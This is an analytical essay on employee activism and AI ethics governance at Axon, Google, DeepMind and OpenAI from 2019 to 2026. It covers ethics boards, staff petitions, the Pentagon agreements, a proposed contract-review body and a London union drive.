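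In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small pilot of a Taser-armed drone, which police would have used only where it might save them from firing a gun. Soon afterwards a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much broader plan to station such drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. The company had never raised this use with the board. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" chief executive Rick Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

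The nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said the same day that it was halting the drone plan (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at eleven, but the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, which the resigning members wrote, gives twelve, which matches the 8–4 vote.

The two boards failed for different reasons. Google employees objected to a member before the council had done any work, and most of the members stayed. Members of Axon's board resigned over a particular decision, after years in which the company had taken some of their advice. That history probably gave their resignations more weight, and they could explain in detail what Axon had done wrong. Axon's experience also counts against the view that an advisory board is worthless without a veto, though it shows how easily a company can bypass such a board.

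The members' success was partly temporary. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new advisory council, which it calls independent, though an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by then, but in September it told The Markup it was still exploring the idea.

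## What employees could and could not change afterwards, 2019 to 2026

### The retaliation dispute

Less than three weeks after Google closed ATEAC, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, two organisers of the 2018 walkout, accused the company of punishing them for their activism. They posted the accusation in an internal letter on 22 April, and ten other employees signed it (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

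Whittaker wrote that after Google announced the end of the council, the company told her that her role would change dramatically. To stay, she wrote, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics at Google and at the AI Now Institute, the outside research group she had co-founded. Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout, her managers told her they would demote her and take away half the people who reported to her. She wrote that they later told her to go on medical leave, although she was not ill, and that Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

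Google denied all of this. A spokesperson told Kowitt that the company often gave employees new assignments as its needs changed, and that "there has been no retaliation here."

Stapleton's complaint is somewhat better supported, because she described a decision that Google later reversed, but it concerned the walkout. Only Whittaker's complaint bears on ATEAC. The timing fits her claim, though Google could have wanted her gone because of her earlier activism, or could have been planning a reorganisation anyway. No public evidence settles the matter. Both women left Google within months, and colleagues considering another petition could see the departures as a warning, whether or not Google's denial was true.

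### What replaced the council

Google had promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but it does not seem to have set up another outside council. Internal reviewers continued to make the company's decisions about ethics.

In 2024, employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, wrote a letter asking management to review military clients' use of the lab's technology and to set up a new governance body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

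In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department whose head had announced ATEAC. The team was supposed to check the work of DeepMind's researchers, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported concerns that it would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

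### Why AI staff had bargaining power

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, tried to explain why AI workers had won as much as they had by then. Part of the answer was bargaining power, the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while bearing one's own. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, took five factors from the literature on unions and applied them to AI staff:

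- **Products.** Online services need constant maintenance, so a company suffers quickly if its staff stop work. Companies that sell to the public also worry more about public opinion than those with a few large clients.
- **The structure of bargaining.** This favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after they left.
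- **Production.** AI companies depended on highly skilled people and could not carry on with a skeleton crew.
- **The labour market.** AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which suggests that companies could not find enough of them.
- **Commitment to collective action.** In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of technology workers in general.

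Belfield thought two changes could weaken this position. First, universities were training more AI researchers, which would make each one easier to replace unless demand grew as fast. A larger community might also be less cohesive, because newcomers would not all have spent years at the same small conferences. Second, if companies moved from research towards implementation, they might need fewer highly skilled people.

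The ATEAC petition fits this account only in part. The organisers did not threaten to quit or stop work, so scarce skills mattered mostly indirectly. They made the council embarrassing to keep, and Google could give it up with little loss. Belfield's definition covers what a company loses by refusing its staff's demands, but the loss from agreeing to them seems just as important.

### OpenAI, November 2023

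The staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had far more bargaining power than the ATEAC petitioners, and they used it against a governance body much stronger than ATEAC. OpenAI's board, which ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed. Altman was back within the week. Of the four remaining directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

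Nearly all of Belfield's conditions favoured the staff. They were hard to replace and almost unanimous, and Microsoft had said it would hire them, so they would have risked little by leaving. If they had left, the board would have governed a company with almost no employees.

But Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and many employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal put at risk. It is hard to say how the employees would have fared if they had wanted something investors opposed.

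OpenAI's staff used their power to overrule the company's board on behalf of the executive it oversaw. Several critics of ATEAC had wanted ethics boards with firm authority. OpenAI's board had that authority but still lost once the staff were ready to leave. Employees can therefore weaken a governance body as well as strengthen one, depending on whose side they take.

### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

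Google's staff lost one of their main gains from 2018 before the next big dispute began. On 4 February 2025, the company revised its AI Principles and removed the pledges not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a July 2026 essay by Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the lab. Turner objected that a company cannot delete its list of forbidden applications and also keep its principles the same. He is right about the text, because the old version ruled out certain uses in advance, while the new test, as he describes it, is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms.

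In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and xAI accepted similar terms, as Nolan reported.

Google was negotiating too. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Sundar Pichai to reject all classified work, which Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April. In a passage quoted by IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, they argued that this was the only way to guarantee that Google would not be associated with serious harms, and warned of "irreparable damage" to its reputation and business. Within about a day, the press was reporting that Google had signed an agreement.

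The agreement says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google would also have to remove any technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

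In 2018 a staff letter about military AI helped end Google's Project Maven contract. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that this success had become harder to repeat. She said that layoffs had weakened the staff and that companies hoped AI could replace some engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the new deal or the letter.

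This is close to what Belfield feared. Cohesion, his second condition, looks especially weak, since people can hardly act together on a contract they haven't heard of. The evidence on his first condition is mixed. Ordinary engineers may have become easier to replace, but companies still competed fiercely for the best researchers.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic matters at least as much, and it has little to do with the labour market. In 2018 Google risked some future business by giving way to its staff. In 2026 it also had to consider that the government might punish it for doing so. Belfield had described military AI as a three-player game in which employees, management and government all had to agree before most companies would work on autonomous weapons, but by 2026 management and government could go ahead without the employees.

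Customers could still change the result somewhat. OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to staff dissent, at least one senior resignation and a boycott of ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Nolan found that Google's deal attracted less attention, although legal experts thought its terms were weaker.

### A review body that Google never adopted

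Turner had spent the two months before the agreement trying to prevent it. He thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He therefore concentrated on one of them, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai he could not stay if Google signed.

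Turner also thought Dean would need something specific to ask for, so he wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Its two standards were that a human must control each decision to use force and that governments may not use the company's AI for bulk profiling of people who are not already under investigation. A Defense AI Review Body would check contracts against these standards.

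The chief scientist would appoint the body's seven members. At least four would come from AI research, two from the teams that work with defence and public-sector clients, and one from another field, such as the law of armed conflict. Members from the client teams would not review their own teams' contracts.

The review would work as follows:

1. Most contracts, such as those for translation or logistics, would go ahead at once, and the body would look at them afterwards.
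2. If a contract might involve targeting or profiling, the body would review it before signature. It would have ten working days and could extend this by up to ten more. (Turner's essay describes the arrangement as capping delays at ten days.)
3. If the body found that a contract broke a standard, the chief scientist or the chief executive would have to correct the problem or explain in writing why the company was going ahead.
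4. A yearly report would tell all AI staff how many times management had overridden the body.

The proposed body would have been advisory, like ATEAC, and could not have blocked a contract. But Turner tried to make it hard to ignore or close. Google had ended ATEAC in an afternoon, whereas management would have had to give AI staff 30 days' notice before changing the new body's mandate or structure, and disclose any unresolved findings. Employees could also have asked whether a project they worked on complied, and the company could not have forced them to stay on one where management had overruled a finding.

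One weakness of the design is that it depends heavily on the chief scientist, who would appoint the members and could remove them if he explained why in writing. The design would also have given staff information more than power. An override count would help employees only if they could act on it, and Google had made organising harder.

Nobody at Google formally rejected the proposal. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the text, but they passed Turner to their own staff, who said an answer would take months. Google signed with the Pentagon before they had answered. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, though he thinks Google could then have walked away.

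Hassabis had once tried to give DeepMind a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. According to Turner, Hassabis later came to doubt that such a board would act well under pressure, and he preferred to rely on trust and his own part in decisions. Turner replied that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency and more money at stake. The 2026 agreement supports Turner's view because it contains no binding limit of the kind staff had asked for, although nobody outside the negotiations knows what Hassabis may have prevented.

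### What remained of the 2018 protest

The Maven protest still affected Google's dealings with the Pentagon eight years later. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some defence officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protests, and some feared it might back out again. Employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, had also just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, which added to these worries. Turner, who quotes the article, believes his organising contributed to them, since he had persuaded Dean and several others to sign.

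The protesters of 2018 made Google look like an unreliable supplier, and that reputation lasted longer than the pledges they had won. It may have slowed Google's negotiations with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon still signed with the company.

Google also reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Turner accepts this as evidence that the company's internal review can affect its decisions. The review system grew out of the 2018 Principles, so the Maven protesters deserve some indirect credit for it. But reviewers can only reject a use they know about. A drone contract has an obvious purpose, whereas an agreement for any lawful purpose lets the Pentagon choose the uses, on classified networks that Google probably cannot monitor.

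### Resignations and the union

Turner left over the agreement. He knew of one other person who had done so by July, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left Google in August but has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned on 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday until she resigned. She also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that when she posted news articles about Nimbus on internal channels,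 Google deleted those that contained the word "genocide".

Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. Other DeepMind staff were challenging the same clause, arguing that it could silence warnings about AI risks, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving, as Breese reported. This concession did not change any military contract, but it removed one of the restrictions that Belfield had counted against employees.

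The London staff were also trying to deal with another of those disadvantages, the lack of a union. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 employees. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described it as potentially the first union at a frontier AI lab. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists the demands:

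- Google should restore its ban on developing AI weapons and mass surveillance tools.
- It should set up independent ethics oversight.
- Staff should be able to refuse projects on moral grounds.

The second demand resembles what DeepMind staff had asked for in 2024, and it would go further than ATEAC, an advisory council that Google itself appointed. Hassabis had already told employees to trust the existing review process. IBTimes UK reported that Liguori found management's reassurances "very broad".

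Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the organisers, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. A union official said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had listened to both sides and acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon, covering 1,200 people, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

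A win would give staff a lasting organisation, which neither the Maven protesters nor Googlers Against Transphobia had. But the legal procedure only covers bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, so Google would not have to negotiate about an ethics body or its military contracts. The union would need to win concessions on these through pressure, perhaps including strikes.

### Comparing the three disputes

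The table uses the worldwide headcount of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which was about 103,000 in spring 2019 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025.

| Case | Demand | Signatories as a share of staff | Cost threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEAC, 2019 | Remove James from the council | 2,476, or about 2.4% | None stated; bad publicity in practice | Google closed the whole council |
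| OpenAI, 2023 | Directors resign and Altman returns | More than 700 of about 770, or over 90% | Mass departure to Microsoft | Altman returned and three of four directors left |
| Google, 2026 | Refuse classified military AI work | More than 600, later about 1,000, or 0.3% to 0.5% | Damage to reputation | Google signed |

The three cases are consistent with the idea that employees win when enough of them sign and they can credibly threaten to leave, but they differ too much in other ways to prove it. The ATEAC petitioners wanted Google to give up something of little value to it, while the signatories of 2026 wanted the company to defy a government that had just punished a competitor for doing so. OpenAI's staff had investors on their side. With only three cases, nobody can separate the effect of a protest's size from the effect of what the company would lose by giving way.

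The three cases are also famous. The press rarely reports that a manager quietly dropped a project after a few engineers objected, and it does not report most objections that fail. The fairest available comparison is between Google in 2018 and Google in 2026, since both disputes concerned military AI at the same company. Even there, the share of staff who signed fell while the labour market weakened, Google restricted internal discussion, competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government became more willing to punish a refusal.
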